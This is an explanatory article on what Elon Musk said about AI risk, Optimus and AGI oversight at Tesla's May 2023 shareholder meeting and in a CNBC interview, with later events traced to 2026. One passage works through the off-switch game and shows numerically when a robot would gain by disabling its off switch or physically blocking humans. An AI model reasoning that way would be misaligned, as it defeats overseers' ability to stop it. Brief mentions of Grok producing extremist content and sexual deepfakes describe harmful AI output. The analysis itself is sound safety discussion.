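# Elon Musk on AI risk and regulation at Tesla's May 2023 shareholder meeting

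## The May 2023 meeting and the AI debate around it

On 16 May 2023 Tesla, the American electric carmaker, held and livestreamed its annual shareholder meeting at its factory in Austin, Texas. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, spoke after the formal votes. He talked mostly about cars, the economy and his workload, but closed his presentation with Optimus, a humanoid robot Tesla was developing. He also told shareholders that he needed to oversee the company's part in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a human can. Soon afterwards, in the same building, he gave a live interview to David Faber of the business channel CNBC, in which he spoke more fully about the dangers of AI.

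On 1 March, eleven weeks before the shareholder meeting, Tesla held an investor day at the same factory, where Musk called AI dangerous and asked for oversight of it.

The three events are easy to confuse because Musk spoke at the same factory, in the same spring, and to an audience of investors each time. InsideEVs' *Top Takeaways From Tesla's 2023 Shareholder Meeting* includes a passage on the profit margins of self-driving cars that Musk actually said to Faber; it matches the interview transcript published by CNBC (2023), down to a doubled "the". InsideEVs credited CNBC and linked to the interview, but a reader in a hurry could miss that. The confusion matters more for AI than for profit margins. If the March request for oversight and the interview's warnings are attributed to the annual meeting, it would seem that Musk called for AI regulation in front of his shareholders. No press account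 of the meeting discussed below reports that he did.

### How the meeting worked

Tesla's *Notice of 2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) scheduled the meeting for 3 p.m. Central Time and announced a public webcast. Seats in the factory were limited, so Tesla allocated them by a random drawing among people who had owned shares on 20 March. According to the event's web page, Tesla's *2023 Annual Shareholder Meeting* (2023), shareholders who joined online could vote and submit written comments on agenda items, and everyone else could watch. Martin Viecha, Tesla's head of investor relations, chaired the meeting. He opened by saying that Tesla's meetings tend to be more fun than other companies' and that this one would have two parts, according to GuruFocus' *Tesla Inc Annual Shareholders Meeting Transcript* (2023).

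The meeting began with voting. Tesla's *Current Report* (2023), filed with the US securities regulator six days later, lists six proposals. Shareholders elected three directors (Musk, the chair Robyn Denholm and the co-founder JB Straubel), approved executive pay, chose to vote on pay every year and ratified the auditor. They rejected a proposal for a report on key-person risk (the danger of depending on particular individuals) and another, raised from the floor, for a report on child and forced labour. None of the six concerned AI, so no shareholder decision backed what Musk said about it as chief executive that afternoon.

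Musk then took the stage and spoke on a range of topics, as Jin and Sriram (2023) reported for Reuters in *Elon Musk says Tesla not immune to tough economy that he foresees*. He expected at least twelve difficult months for the world economy. He said deliveries of the Cybertruck, Tesla's long-delayed pickup, would start that year, and he hoped eventually to build a quarter of a million annually. He also said two new mass-market models were coming, but gave few details. He promised an audit of the cobalt mines in Tesla's supply chain, with a webcam so that anyone could check for child labor. He discussed Optimus last and, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla’s future is the Optimus humanoid robot, not cars* (2023), spent longer on it than on the Cybertruck.

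Audience questions made up the rest. When an investor suggested that Tesla try advertising, which it had always avoided, Musk agreed on the spot. He told Faber shortly afterwards that the questions "are not scripted in any way" and that he had made the decision on stage. His remark about overseeing AGI, which he made while dismissing talk that he might step down, may have been unprepared too.

The advertising made news. *Elon Musk has gotten over his aversion to advertising Tesla’s cars* (Hull and O'Kane, 2023), written for Bloomberg, covered little else. Reuters led with the economy, and the Associated Press led with Musk's assurance that he was staying.

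### AGI, Full Self-Driving and Optimus as they stood

Nobody had built AGI in May 2023, and people used the term to mean different things. That spring, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute described it as AI competitive with humanity's best at almost any task, which is a higher bar than matching an ordinary person. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, said it assumed AGI was possible and would come sooner than many had expected, but acknowledged that it might be wrong.

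"Real-world AI" is Musk's term for AI that perceives and acts in physical surroundings. He told shareholders that Tesla was developing a generalized form of it for its cars, and that it could be transferred to almost any other machine. Tesla Oracle's writer took this to be a statement about AGI, but generalized real-world AI is different from AGI. A car that could drive on any road in the world would have a very general driving skill, but it still could not draft a contract or prove a theorem.

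Tesla hoped to reach that goal with Full Self-Driving (FSD), which was driver-assistance software despite its name. It cost $15,000 and needed human supervision, according to ElectrifiedMag's *Tesla Shareholder Meeting Minus The Clapping Seals*. The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Elon Musk dismisses speculation that he’ll step down as Tesla CEO* (2023) that Tesla told drivers on its own website that the cars could not drive themselves. US safety regulators had forced a recall because the software sometimes disobeyed traffic laws. The recall covered more than 360,000 vehicles, according to Fortune's coverage of the investor day (2023), and the remedy was an online software update. Musk told the May meeting that FSD was getting close to being safer than a human driver. He had also said that the system should be ready that year, a prediction he had been making for several years.

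Optimus was still a prototype. Tesla had introduced the idea about two years before the meeting, and in April 2022, according to Tesmanian, Musk hoped to have a first version in production during 2023. At Tesla's AI Day in 2022, the model intended for production could not yet walk on its own, so Tesla demonstrated a rougher machine called Bumble-C. Shareholders in Austin saw a video of at least five robots walking around a workshop, picking things up and limiting their motor force enough to handle an egg. Tesmanian reports that Tesla had shot the video only hours earlier. Hope (2023), in *Tesla’s Optimus Humanoid Robot’s Progress Revealed*, found the online response much warmer than after AI Day. The progress looks real, but a company's own video is weak evidence of how reliably a robot works.

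The robots carried the same computer as the cars. Tesla Oracle concluded from this that the robot automatically acquires whatever a Tesla car learns. The same article quotes Musk making a more careful claim, that as FSD gets closer to generalized AI, its software becomes transferable to a robot. A robot running that software would still have a great deal to learn, including how to use its hands, which driving doesn't teach.

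### The pause letter

Much of the debate about AI that spring centered on an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March 2023. A week later, Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that Musk had signed it.

The institute and its co-signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest language model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Existing systems could stay in use, and other AI research could continue. The letter did not define "more powerful", but the institute later suggested measuring it by the amount of computation used to train a model. It also said that the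 request affected only a very small pool of developers. The pause would almost certainly not have applied to FSD or Optimus.

The signatories wanted a pause mainly because laboratories were racing to build systems that even their makers could not "understand, predict, or reliably control", just as those systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks. They feared floods of propaganda and the loss of jobs, including fulfilling ones. In the longer term, they feared that machine minds might outnumber and replace us, and that we might lose control of civilization. They wanted the laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, with outside auditors checking compliance. They also held that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a principle that fits poorly with Musk's announcement two months later that he personally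 needed to oversee AGI at Tesla.

The letter also called for regulation, including new authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Musk's signature is some evidence that he favoured all these measures, but weaker evidence than a speech would be. The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign, and the institute accepted that not all of them agreed with every point.

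Kahn collected several criticisms of the letter. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs Landing AI, called the moratorium a terrible idea. He saw AI already helping in education, health care and food. He also thought that only governments could enforce a pause, and that letting them pause technologies they did not understand would set a bad precedent. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected that the letter fed the hype about AI, while the actual harms were concentrated power and a polluted supply of information. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. Ng's doubt about enforcing a pause held up best. Looking back for the institute after a year, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, counted more than 30,000 signatures but conceded that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped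 up.

Musk was himself involved in developing AI. He ran Tesla, which was selling FSD and building Optimus. He had also co-founded OpenAI in 2015, given it more than any other early donor, and left its board in 2018. By May 2023 he was preparing a new AI company, then known as X.AI and later as xAI.

The most prominent request for AI regulation on the day of Tesla's meeting came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a US Senate hearing. O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, reported for the Associated Press that Altman testified government intervention would be critical. According to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, he proposed a new agency and licensing and testing requirements before a model's release.

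### Who recorded which remarks

Tesla put a full recording of the meeting on YouTube, which takes precedence over any written account where the wording differs. GuruFocus sells a transcript. Tesla Motors Club, an owners' forum, has a machine-generated summary that misspells the first name of Tesla's chair and carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The summary can help a reader find a passage in the recording, but it can't establish what anyone said. CNBC's transcript is the main text for the interview, though the channel calls it unofficial and it contains errors. For example, it has Musk telling Faber that "a human dimension" is extremely rare when the car drives, where he surely said "intervention".

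Most readers relied on the press for accounts of the meeting. The news agencies paid almost no attention to AI. The technology site Wccftech (2023) reported the remark about AGI and embedded a post and video clip by the Twitter user Sawyer Merritt. *Elon Musk promises Cybertrucks, robot podcasts, and even Tesla ads* (2023), from the trade newsletter Tech Brew, paid more attention to AI than the agencies did but less than Wccftech.

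| Account | What it has Musk telling shareholders about AI |
|---|---|
| Jin and Sriram (Reuters) | Nothing |
| Hull and O'Kane (Bloomberg) | Nothing |
| Fortune (Associated Press) | FSD is getting close to being safer than human driving |
| Tech Brew | Optimus will first do jobs people don't want, and will make up most of Tesla's long-term value |
| Tesla Oracle | FSD software can move to robots; demand could reach 10 to 20 billion robots; Tesla must avoid a "Terminator scenario" |
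| Wccftech | Tesla will play an important part in AI and AGI, and Musk needs to oversee that |
| ElectrifiedMag | In paraphrase: he wants to oversee the AI software behind future self-driving vehicles and robots |

The accounts differ on how Musk answered a question about stepping down. The Associated Press reported that a shareholder asked him to deny that he would, and that he replied "It ain't so" without further discussion. Merritt's post pairs the same denial with the sentence about AGI. Either the AP cut the answer short or Musk returned to the subject later in the session. In both cases the clip is the better evidence that he made the AGI remark, and someone who had read only the AP's report would have concluded that he gave no reason for staying.

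Musk most likely did not call for AI regulation at the meeting, since neither Reuters nor Tesla Oracle reported that he did. One outlet's omission is weak evidence by itself. Reuters also left out Optimus, though Musk had ended his presentation with it. But a call for regulation would have been an easy headline, because Altman had asked the Senate for regulation that same day and Musk had signed the pause letter. Tesla Oracle's account doesn't mention one either, though it includes his joke about the Terminator.

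## What Musk told shareholders about robots and artificial general intelligence

Apart from his forecasts for FSD, Musk spoke about AI three times at the meeting: when he presented Optimus, when he explained why he would stay on as chief executive, and when a late question led him to discuss the robot's safety. A Chinese account of the meeting, 42HOW's *Elon Musk Unveils Tesla's Bold Future at 2023 Shareholder Meeting* (2023), remarked on how little time he gave to AI overall.

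### Driving software and ten billion robots

Musk based his case for Optimus on the claim that FSD's software would carry over to a robot. He pointed out that people can walk but also drive a car, fly a plane or ride a horse, and argued that a machine with a general understanding of the physical world should be able to switch bodies in the same way. New Atlas' *Tesla's Optimus robot is learning to navigate, sense and pick things up* quotes him as concluding that such AI "can be transferred to basically anything".

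The analogy works against Tesla, because someone who learns to drive at seventeen has already spent years walking, grasping things and falling over, whereas Tesla started with driving. Some of what a car learns should still carry over, such as recognising objects and mapping a space, and New Atlas reported that Optimus did use systems from the cars to sense and navigate its surroundings. Tesla's video showed how the company was teaching the robot to use its hands, which driving doesn't teach. Workers in motion-tracking suits and head-mounted cameras performed simple tasks, and a virtual model of the robot copied them and learned common patterns of movement. New Atlas' writer preferred the method of a rival, Sanctuary AI, whose operators controlled the robot remotely and could see and feel only what it sensed. Tesla's method recorded how a human picks something up, but not what the robot would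 sense while doing it.

Three years later, Tesla was still working through problems with Optimus's AI architecture, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026), which reported on the company's October 2026 earnings call. Tesla had no fleet of robots collecting data as its cars do for FSD, so it planned to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". Tesla would have little need for the academy if its driving software transferred to basically anything.

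Musk also told shareholders that nearly everyone would want a robot, and some would want more than one. He put demand at perhaps 10 billion units, or 20 billion "if the ratio is say 2 to 1", according to the clip transcript in CEOInterviews' *Elon Musk on Optimus robot*. Fortune (2023) reported that he had already predicted at the investor day in March that humanoid robots could outnumber humans.

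About 8 billion people were alive in 2023, so one or two robots per person would total 8 billion or 16 billion. Musk's figures assume a population of 10 billion, which UN demographers expect around 2060. That discrepancy is small for a number he himself called crazy. A larger problem is that he estimated how many robots people would want without giving a price, and economic demand depends on price. His estimate counts everyone as a customer, including newborns and the very poor.

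If each robot lasted ten years, manufacturers would have to build a billion a year to keep 10 billion in use, roughly eleven times the world's annual vehicle production. Tesla designed its robot line in Fremont, California, for a million a year, so that would take a thousand such lines. Musk's other prediction, that Optimus would provide most of Tesla's long-term value, could come true with a tiny fraction of 10 billion robots if Tesla sold them at a good profit before rivals did. Lambert thought two rivals, XPeng and Boston Dynamics, were at least as far along as Tesla.

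Tesla has repeatedly missed its dates for Optimus. In January 2025, the company aimed to produce several thousand robots that year (Fortune, 2025). Musk had predicted 5,000, which he probably did not reach, according to TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*. Tesla then closed its Model S and Model X lines at Fremont to make room for Optimus, and in its update for the second quarter of 2026 it told investors to expect production later that year. Production did begin, and in October the company described it as an "Early Ramp" without giving a figure for output, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). Musk said on the October call that reaching the full rate of about 20,000 robots a week would take at least a year. He expected the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027.

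Musk's ambitions had grown by 2026. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reported that at the annual meeting on 3 December 2026 he forecast that Optimus could eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue. It added that Tesla so far reports no revenue from the robot. 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, wrote for China's National Business Daily that Tesla had started building a second robot factory, in Austin, with far more capacity than Fremont. None of this refutes Musk's 2023 forecast, because he never attached a date to it, but without a date the forecast can't fail and is nearly useless to an investor.

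During the same presentation, Musk warned about the robots he was promoting. He said Tesla had to make sure "that we don't have a Terminator scenario", and Tesla Oracle also reports that he joked, "It's all fun and games until Terminator shows up". In *The Terminator*, a 1984 film, a military computer system turns on humanity and sends machines to kill the survivors. Musk didn't explain whether he was worried about robots that turn on people of their own accord, or robots that somebody hijacks or deploys as soldiers. These dangers call for different precautions, and he proposed none at that point.

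The danger Musk joked about would be greater with the billions of robots he forecast than with five prototypes in a workshop. Billions of robots running the same software would share the same faults, and if Tesla updated them online, as it does its cars, a bad or malicious update could reach all of them within days. Musk didn't make this connection on stage, but he raised the danger himself while trying to interest investors in the product, which a purely promotional speech would have left out.

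### Musk as the safeguard

Roughly half an hour into the questions, Musk denied that he would step down. He said Tesla would "play an important role in AI and AGI" and added, "I need to oversee that to make sure it's good", according to CNBC's report, *Tesla 2023 shareholder meeting* (2023). Both CNBC and 42HOW place this remark directly after the denial, so the Associated Press most likely cut the answer short.

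"Good" could mean safe or just well made. Musk was explaining why he would stay in his job, and a chief executive might say the same about any product. But he probably had safety at least partly in mind, given his joke about the Terminator earlier that afternoon and his signature on the pause letter. If so, he was offering shareholders his continued leadership as a safeguard.

An hour earlier, shareholders had voted on a proposal about Tesla's dependence on Musk. Tesla's *2023 Proxy Statement* (2023) includes the proposal, which came from Sumtris, an Icelandic company that owned more than 100 shares. It asked the board to publish and maintain a report on key-person risk. The report would identify the people whose loss would hurt Tesla most, document how Tesla would replace them, and show that it was training successors, planning its communications and limiting the financial damage. In support,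 Sumtris quoted Tesla's admission to regulators that it was "highly dependent on the services of Elon Musk". It also cited a Morgan Stanley finding that large American companies whose chief executives left in 2017 trailed the market by 11% over the next twelve months.

The board opposed the idea, arguing that a public list of key people would tell competitors whom to recruit and that executives who weren't on it might leave. It also said that it already planned for succession in private. The point about recruitment is reasonable, but Tesla could have described its process without naming anyone. Shareholders rejected the proposal by 1,768.9 million votes to 109.8 million (Tesla, 2023), so just under 6% of the votes cast for or against supported it. The proposal's backers weren't hostile to Musk. The speaker who presented it began by thanking him, according to the machine-made summary at Tesla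 Motors Club.

Sumtris was thinking about the share price, and its proposal didn't mention AI. But if Musk's oversight keeps Tesla's AI good, as his answer suggested, then losing him is a safety risk as well as a financial one. Shareholders had just declined to ask for a public plan for that.

As the one powerful executive in charge, Musk could stop a product or delay a launch without persuading a committee, and everyone would know whom to blame if he didn't. A chief executive who talks about the danger is also more likely to act on it than one who has never considered it. But the arrangement lasts only as long as he stays, keeps his health and pays attention, and CNBC reported that some institutional investors were already complaining that Twitter was distracting him. The arrangement also offers no protection against his mistakes, since nobody else is responsible for catching them, and it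 gives outsiders no standard for checking whether the AI is good. Musk also had a conflict of interest, because he would decide whether Optimus was safe enough to sell while expecting it to provide most of Tesla's value.

Tesla's board is formally responsible for overseeing the company's major risks. The proxy statement divides them among four committees and lists finance, cybersecurity, privacy, pay, succession and what the company tells the public, but not AI.

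### Musk's later demands for voting control

In January 2024, Musk wrote on X (formerly Twitter) that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build such products outside Tesla. He held about 13% at the time, partly because he had sold billions of dollars' worth of Tesla shares to buy Twitter. He wrote that he wanted enough votes to be influential, but "not so much that I can't be overturned".

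That condition partly answers the objection to relying on one person. A shareholder with a quarter of the votes can usually defeat a hostile campaign, but the other shareholders can still outvote him if he goes badly wrong. The threat to build elsewhere is harder to reconcile with a concern for safety. Moving the work to another company wouldn't make the robots any safer, and Tesla's shareholders would lose what influence they had over it.

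On an earnings call in October 2025 he put the argument more starkly. He worried that he might build an enormous "robot army" and that shareholders could then remove him, and he said he didn't feel comfortable building it without strong influence over the company. Whoever controls millions of capable robots has real power, and it would be alarming if that power could change hands in a takeover fight. But if control of the robots is that dangerous, people outside Tesla have as much reason to worry about an owner they can't remove as Musk has to worry about his successor.

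Days later, Tesla (2025) sent shareholders a letter asking them to approve a new pay plan for Musk. It described the fundamental question as whether they wanted to retain him as chief executive. Sumtris had wanted the board to plan for this dependence on Musk, and the board was now using it as an argument for paying him. Shareholders approved the plan that November. Molla's *The wildest stuff Elon Musk said at Tesla's shareholder meeting* describes him coming on stage afterwards to dancing robots.

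The plan could give Musk shares worth $1 trillion, but he gets them, and the votes that come with them, only as Tesla meets targets for its market value and operations. One operational target is delivering a million robots, so shipping robots would help increase the influence over Tesla that Musk says he needs to build them responsibly. By November 2026 he had met none of the targets, according to *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* (Mullick, 2026), which summarises a Reuters analysis. Meeting all of them would give him about 29% of the votes, slightly more than he had asked for in 2024.

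A merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, could increase his voting power much further. *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026) reported that the two companies' boards formed special committees in October 2026 to explore one. Mullick cites an estimate by Barclays analysts that, if SpaceX bought Tesla at current valuations, Musk would own about 37% of the combined company and control 56% of its votes. He would gain that control without having to deliver any robots. The other shareholders could no longer outvote him, so the deal would break the limit he proposed in 2024. But Denholm, who leads Tesla's committee, told the December 2026 meeting that the two sides had no agreement and that she couldn't guarantee one. At the same meeting, shareholders re-elected Musk to the board for three more years.

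### The local off switch

The only concrete safety measure Musk mentioned at the 2023 meeting was that Optimus would need "a local means of turning it off". He said this late in the meeting, about an hour and thirty-five minutes into the recording, after a shareholder asked, according to 42HOW, whether the robot would go to Mars. Musk replied that Optimus was not a deep thinker and couldn't yet cook eggs. He said Tesla first had to get it doing simple jobs that people don't want, then work out how to build it in quantity and make it safe, and that he couldn't emphasise safety enough. Optimus wasn't yet intelligent enough to be "pondering questions like Mars", he said, though one day it might be.

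New Atlas quotes these words but leaves a gap after the mention of the off switch, so Musk may have said more about it. The Tesla Motors Club summary confirms the substance. If 42HOW has the question right, Musk's remark about Mars meant that the robot couldn't yet cope with Mars, not that it was too simple to be dangerous.

A local off switch works on the spot, without a network connection. This matters most if somebody takes over the robot remotely. An attacker who controls the connection can block a stop command sent over the internet, but not a button that cuts power to the motors. The button also helps with ordinary malfunctions, such as an arm that keeps pressing when it should let go. It has to bypass the robot's main software, though, or the fault that causes the malfunction may disable the button too. Someone also has to be close enough to press it, and a two-legged machine that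 suddenly loses power may fall on them. If a bad update affected a million robots at once, people would have to stop them one by one. Tesla could add a remote stop for the whole fleet, but that would give attackers another target.

A robot with its own reasons to stay switched on is a different problem. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) worked out when a robot would leave its off switch alone. Their robot is considering an action but is uncertain of U, the action's value to a human. It can act at once, turn itself off (worth 0), or wait and let the human decide. A human who knows U and chooses well will allow the action if U is positive and press the switch if U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the values of U the robot thinks possible. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), the value of the better of the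 other two options.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the human will prevent the bad outcome, so the robot has a reason to keep the switch working. Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10 and expects the human to press the switch by mistake one time in ten. Waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10, so even a robot that wants what the human wants does better by ignoring or disabling the switch. A robot with some other fixed goal would have a reason to resist whenever being off would keep it from that goal, and a humanoid could use its hands to cover a button or hold someone back.

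A well-designed off button would have dealt with most of the danger from the Optimus of 2023, since nothing suggests that it could reason about its own shutdown. A button would not be enough for the robot Musk forecast, which would have a general understanding of the world. That robot's safety would also depend on what it is trying to do and how sure it is of being right, and Musk didn't discuss either with shareholders.

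Optimus was still some way from that in late 2026. On the October call, Musk said the hands were the main difficulty, because the fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but survive constant wear. He also wanted to be sure the robot wouldn't wear out after a month. He promised a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. Tesla plans to start with industrial customers, whose staff it can train to use an off switch. But Musk told the December meeting that in about a year Optimus could be in homes, where the person nearest the switch may be a child.

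## The CNBC interview given after the meeting

Faber's interview with Musk began about twenty minutes after the shareholder meeting ended. They discussed advertising, car prices, China and Twitter before turning to AI near the end, while Tesla's directors waited for Musk to join a board meeting.

### A chance that is "not zero"

Faber asked Musk what percentage chance he gave to AI destroying humanity. Musk gave no number, but he called AGI a double-edged sword and said nobody could easily predict what would follow it. He saw a strong probability that it would make life much better and some chance that it would destroy humanity. "Hopefully that chance is small, but it's not zero," he said, according to CNBC's transcript. He concluded that we should take "whatever actions we can think of to minimize the probability that AI goes wrong".

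The argument is persuasive because the loss would be so large. With 8 billion people alive, an action that cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives on average, even ignoring future generations. That justifies a lot of effort, but not every action, because some would delay the benefits Musk thought likely. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. A reduction of a tenth of a point would then justify a delay of up to about sixteen months, and a reduction of a full point up to about thirteen years. So whether to delay depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk, which can't be determined from knowing only that the risk is "not zero".

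Earlier in the interview, Musk had reasoned more carefully about a different risk, election fraud. He said some fraud was bound to occur among 100 million votes, but that there had been too little to change the result of the 2020 US election. He was right to consider how large the risk was, and the same question applies to AI.

Taken literally, minimising the probability would mean never building AGI, which Musk wasn't proposing. He may only have meant that sensible precautions are worthwhile, which few people would dispute. Expensive precautions are harder to decide on, and he didn't say which of those he would accept.

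Musk was more specific about disinformation, a smaller danger. When Faber mentioned that Altman had warned the Senate that day about AI-driven disinformation, Musk replied that it was already happening "big time". He said AI could now pass basically every test of whether a user is human, so Twitter was asking users to verify themselves with a phone number, a credit card and a payment of $8 a month. He thought nobody could do this for a million fake accounts without leaving a trace. The fees would come to $8 million a month, which a government could afford, so the main obstacle would be getting the phone numbers and cards. Twitter also had a commercial reason to sell verification, which would make large bot networks more expensive but can't show whether a person or a machine wrote a post.

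Musk was uneasy even about a future in which AI turned out well. Asked what career advice he gave his children, he wondered how people would find meaning once AI could do their jobs better than they could. He said he needed a "deliberate suspension of disbelief" to stay motivated at work.

### Signing the pause letter, starting a company

When Faber brought up the pause letter, Musk said that his friend Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had wanted him to sign it. "I knew it would be futile," Musk said, adding that he signed to be on record as recommending a pause. *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he gave the same explanation at a conference in France a month later.

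Musk was right that the laboratories wouldn't pause. Mollman quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, calling it a collective action problem. Each laboratory might prefer that everyone stopped, but one that stopped alone would fall behind, so they all carry on. A signature can still help, because laboratories are more likely to agree to stop if they know that others want to. But Musk could have done more than sign, by promising to hold back his own AI company if the others did the same.

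Musk founded X.AI on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter calling for a pause. CNBC's *Elon Musk Claims He's the Reason ChatGPT-Owner OpenAI Exists* dates the incorporation to April and says he went ahead despite signing. X.AI had no system yet, so he wasn't breaking the terms of the pause, but six months without progress at OpenAI would have helped a newcomer catch up.

This makes it easy to suspect that his warnings were self-serving. OpenAI made a similar charge in April 2025, when it countersued Musk and alleged that he was deliberately trying to slow it down for his own benefit. OpenAI was his competitor, so it was not a neutral judge. Musk's motives also don't determine whether AI is dangerous, and by his own account he was warning people about it years before he had a company to protect. The charge is stronger against the pause than against the warnings, because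 the pause would have helped him while holding back others.

Faber asked how X.AI would differ from OpenAI or Alphabet, Google's parent company. Musk said it wasn't the time to discuss it and promised a launch event. A month earlier, though, he had told Fox News that he planned a "maximum truth-seeking AI" called TruthGPT, according to The Hill's *Musk* (2023).

### Musk's account of OpenAI

In the interview, Musk's stated reason for founding OpenAI was roughly that having a careful competitor build a technology he feared was better than having none. He didn't use that argument to defend X.AI.

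Musk said he used to be close friends with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and would stay at his house and talk about AI late into the night. He said he urged caution and found Page "quite cavalier". The final straw, he said, was that Page called him a "specist" for favouring human consciousness over machine consciousness. By then Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind and, by Musk's estimate, employed three-quarters of the world's AI talent. He wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight and the opposite of Google, so it would be a nonprofit and release its software as open source. CNBC couldn't reach Page for comment, so this account of their private conversations comes only from Musk.

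A nonprofit has less reason to cut corners for money, and open source stops one company from keeping the technology to itself. But open source also makes the technology available to anyone who wants to misuse it, and a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it. Musk told Faber he was worried about both a monopoly and the AI itself, though openness makes much more sense if the main danger is a monopoly.

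"I am the reason OpenAI exists," Musk said. He claimed to have chosen the name, recruited the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and given "some number on the order of $50 million". OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution at $38 million, and his own later court filings put it at $44 million. His estimate was a little high but fair for an unprepared answer. He had reportedly committed to giving $1 billion, but by either figure he gave less than a twentieth of that.

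Faber asked whether he should have got some control in return. "I fully admit to being a huge idiot here," Musk replied. In *Elon Musk has regrets about ChatGPT*, Berger (2023) took this as regret about not having a larger stake, but Faber had asked about governance. Musk didn't mention that he had tried to get control in early 2018, when he proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into Tesla. The other founders refused. He had been willing to accept a for-profit OpenAI if he ran it, which weakens his complaint that OpenAI later became a for-profit business, a change he compared to a rainforest charity turning into a lumber company.

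He also worried that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, might have more control than OpenAI's leaders realised. He said Microsoft had rights to the software and the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and could cut OpenAI off at any point. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, strongly denied that his company controlled OpenAI. They could both have been right, because a company can have an independent board and still depend on one supplier. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received 27% of the new for-profit company and the original nonprofit received 26%, so neither had a majority.

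### The lawsuit

Faber asked whether Musk had sued OpenAI. Musk hadn't, but he said the company's change "doesn't seem legal". In February 2024, he sued in a California state court, and that August he filed a new suit in federal court. He accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning their founding mission for profit, and Microsoft of helping them. He sought as much as $180 billion of the companies' gains, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and shortly before the trial he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity.

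Musk lost the case on 18 May 2026. After a trial of about three weeks, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once. According to Fortune (2026), she said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

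Musk is right that nobody ruled on his central accusation. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. The trial did even less to settle whether OpenAI had become careless about safety, because the judge excluded the risk of human extinction from its scope. But an appeal will be difficult, because whether he had missed the deadline was a question of fact, and the jury answered it unanimously.

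Musk's companies have brought two other cases against OpenAI. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a claim that OpenAI had stolen trade secrets through a former xAI engineer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). In the other case, the companies accuse OpenAI and Apple of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September, and a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

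### What became of xAI

Musk answered Faber's question about his new company in July 2023, when he announced it as xAI. He said it would be "maximally truth-seeking" and argued that training an AI to be politically correct was dangerous because it would teach the AI to mislead people. An honest AI is easier to supervise than one that deceives its makers, but it can still help someone build a weapon, and its honesty doesn't determine what it will try to do.

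xAI began as a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated duty to the public as well as to its shareholders. It had dropped that status by May 2024, a year after Musk told Faber that the profit motive could make AI dangerous. It did release its first model, Grok-1, as open source. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", days after Musk announced that he had improved it. From that December, Grok produced sexual deepfakes of women and children at users' request, which led to lawsuits and investigations in several countries. These failures are far from the extinction Musk warned about, but they are poor evidence that xAI is the careful competitor.

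xAI merged with X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought it in February 2026. By the end of March, all eleven researchers who had founded it with Musk had left. Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* that the company took that name in July. In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

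### Full autonomy "this year"

Musk was more forthcoming about Tesla's own AI. Faber reminded him that he had promised full autonomy for 2019 and 2020. Musk admitted to "somewhat of a pathological optimism" but insisted he had only said it would probably happen. Asked when it would happen, he said it looked like it would be that year.

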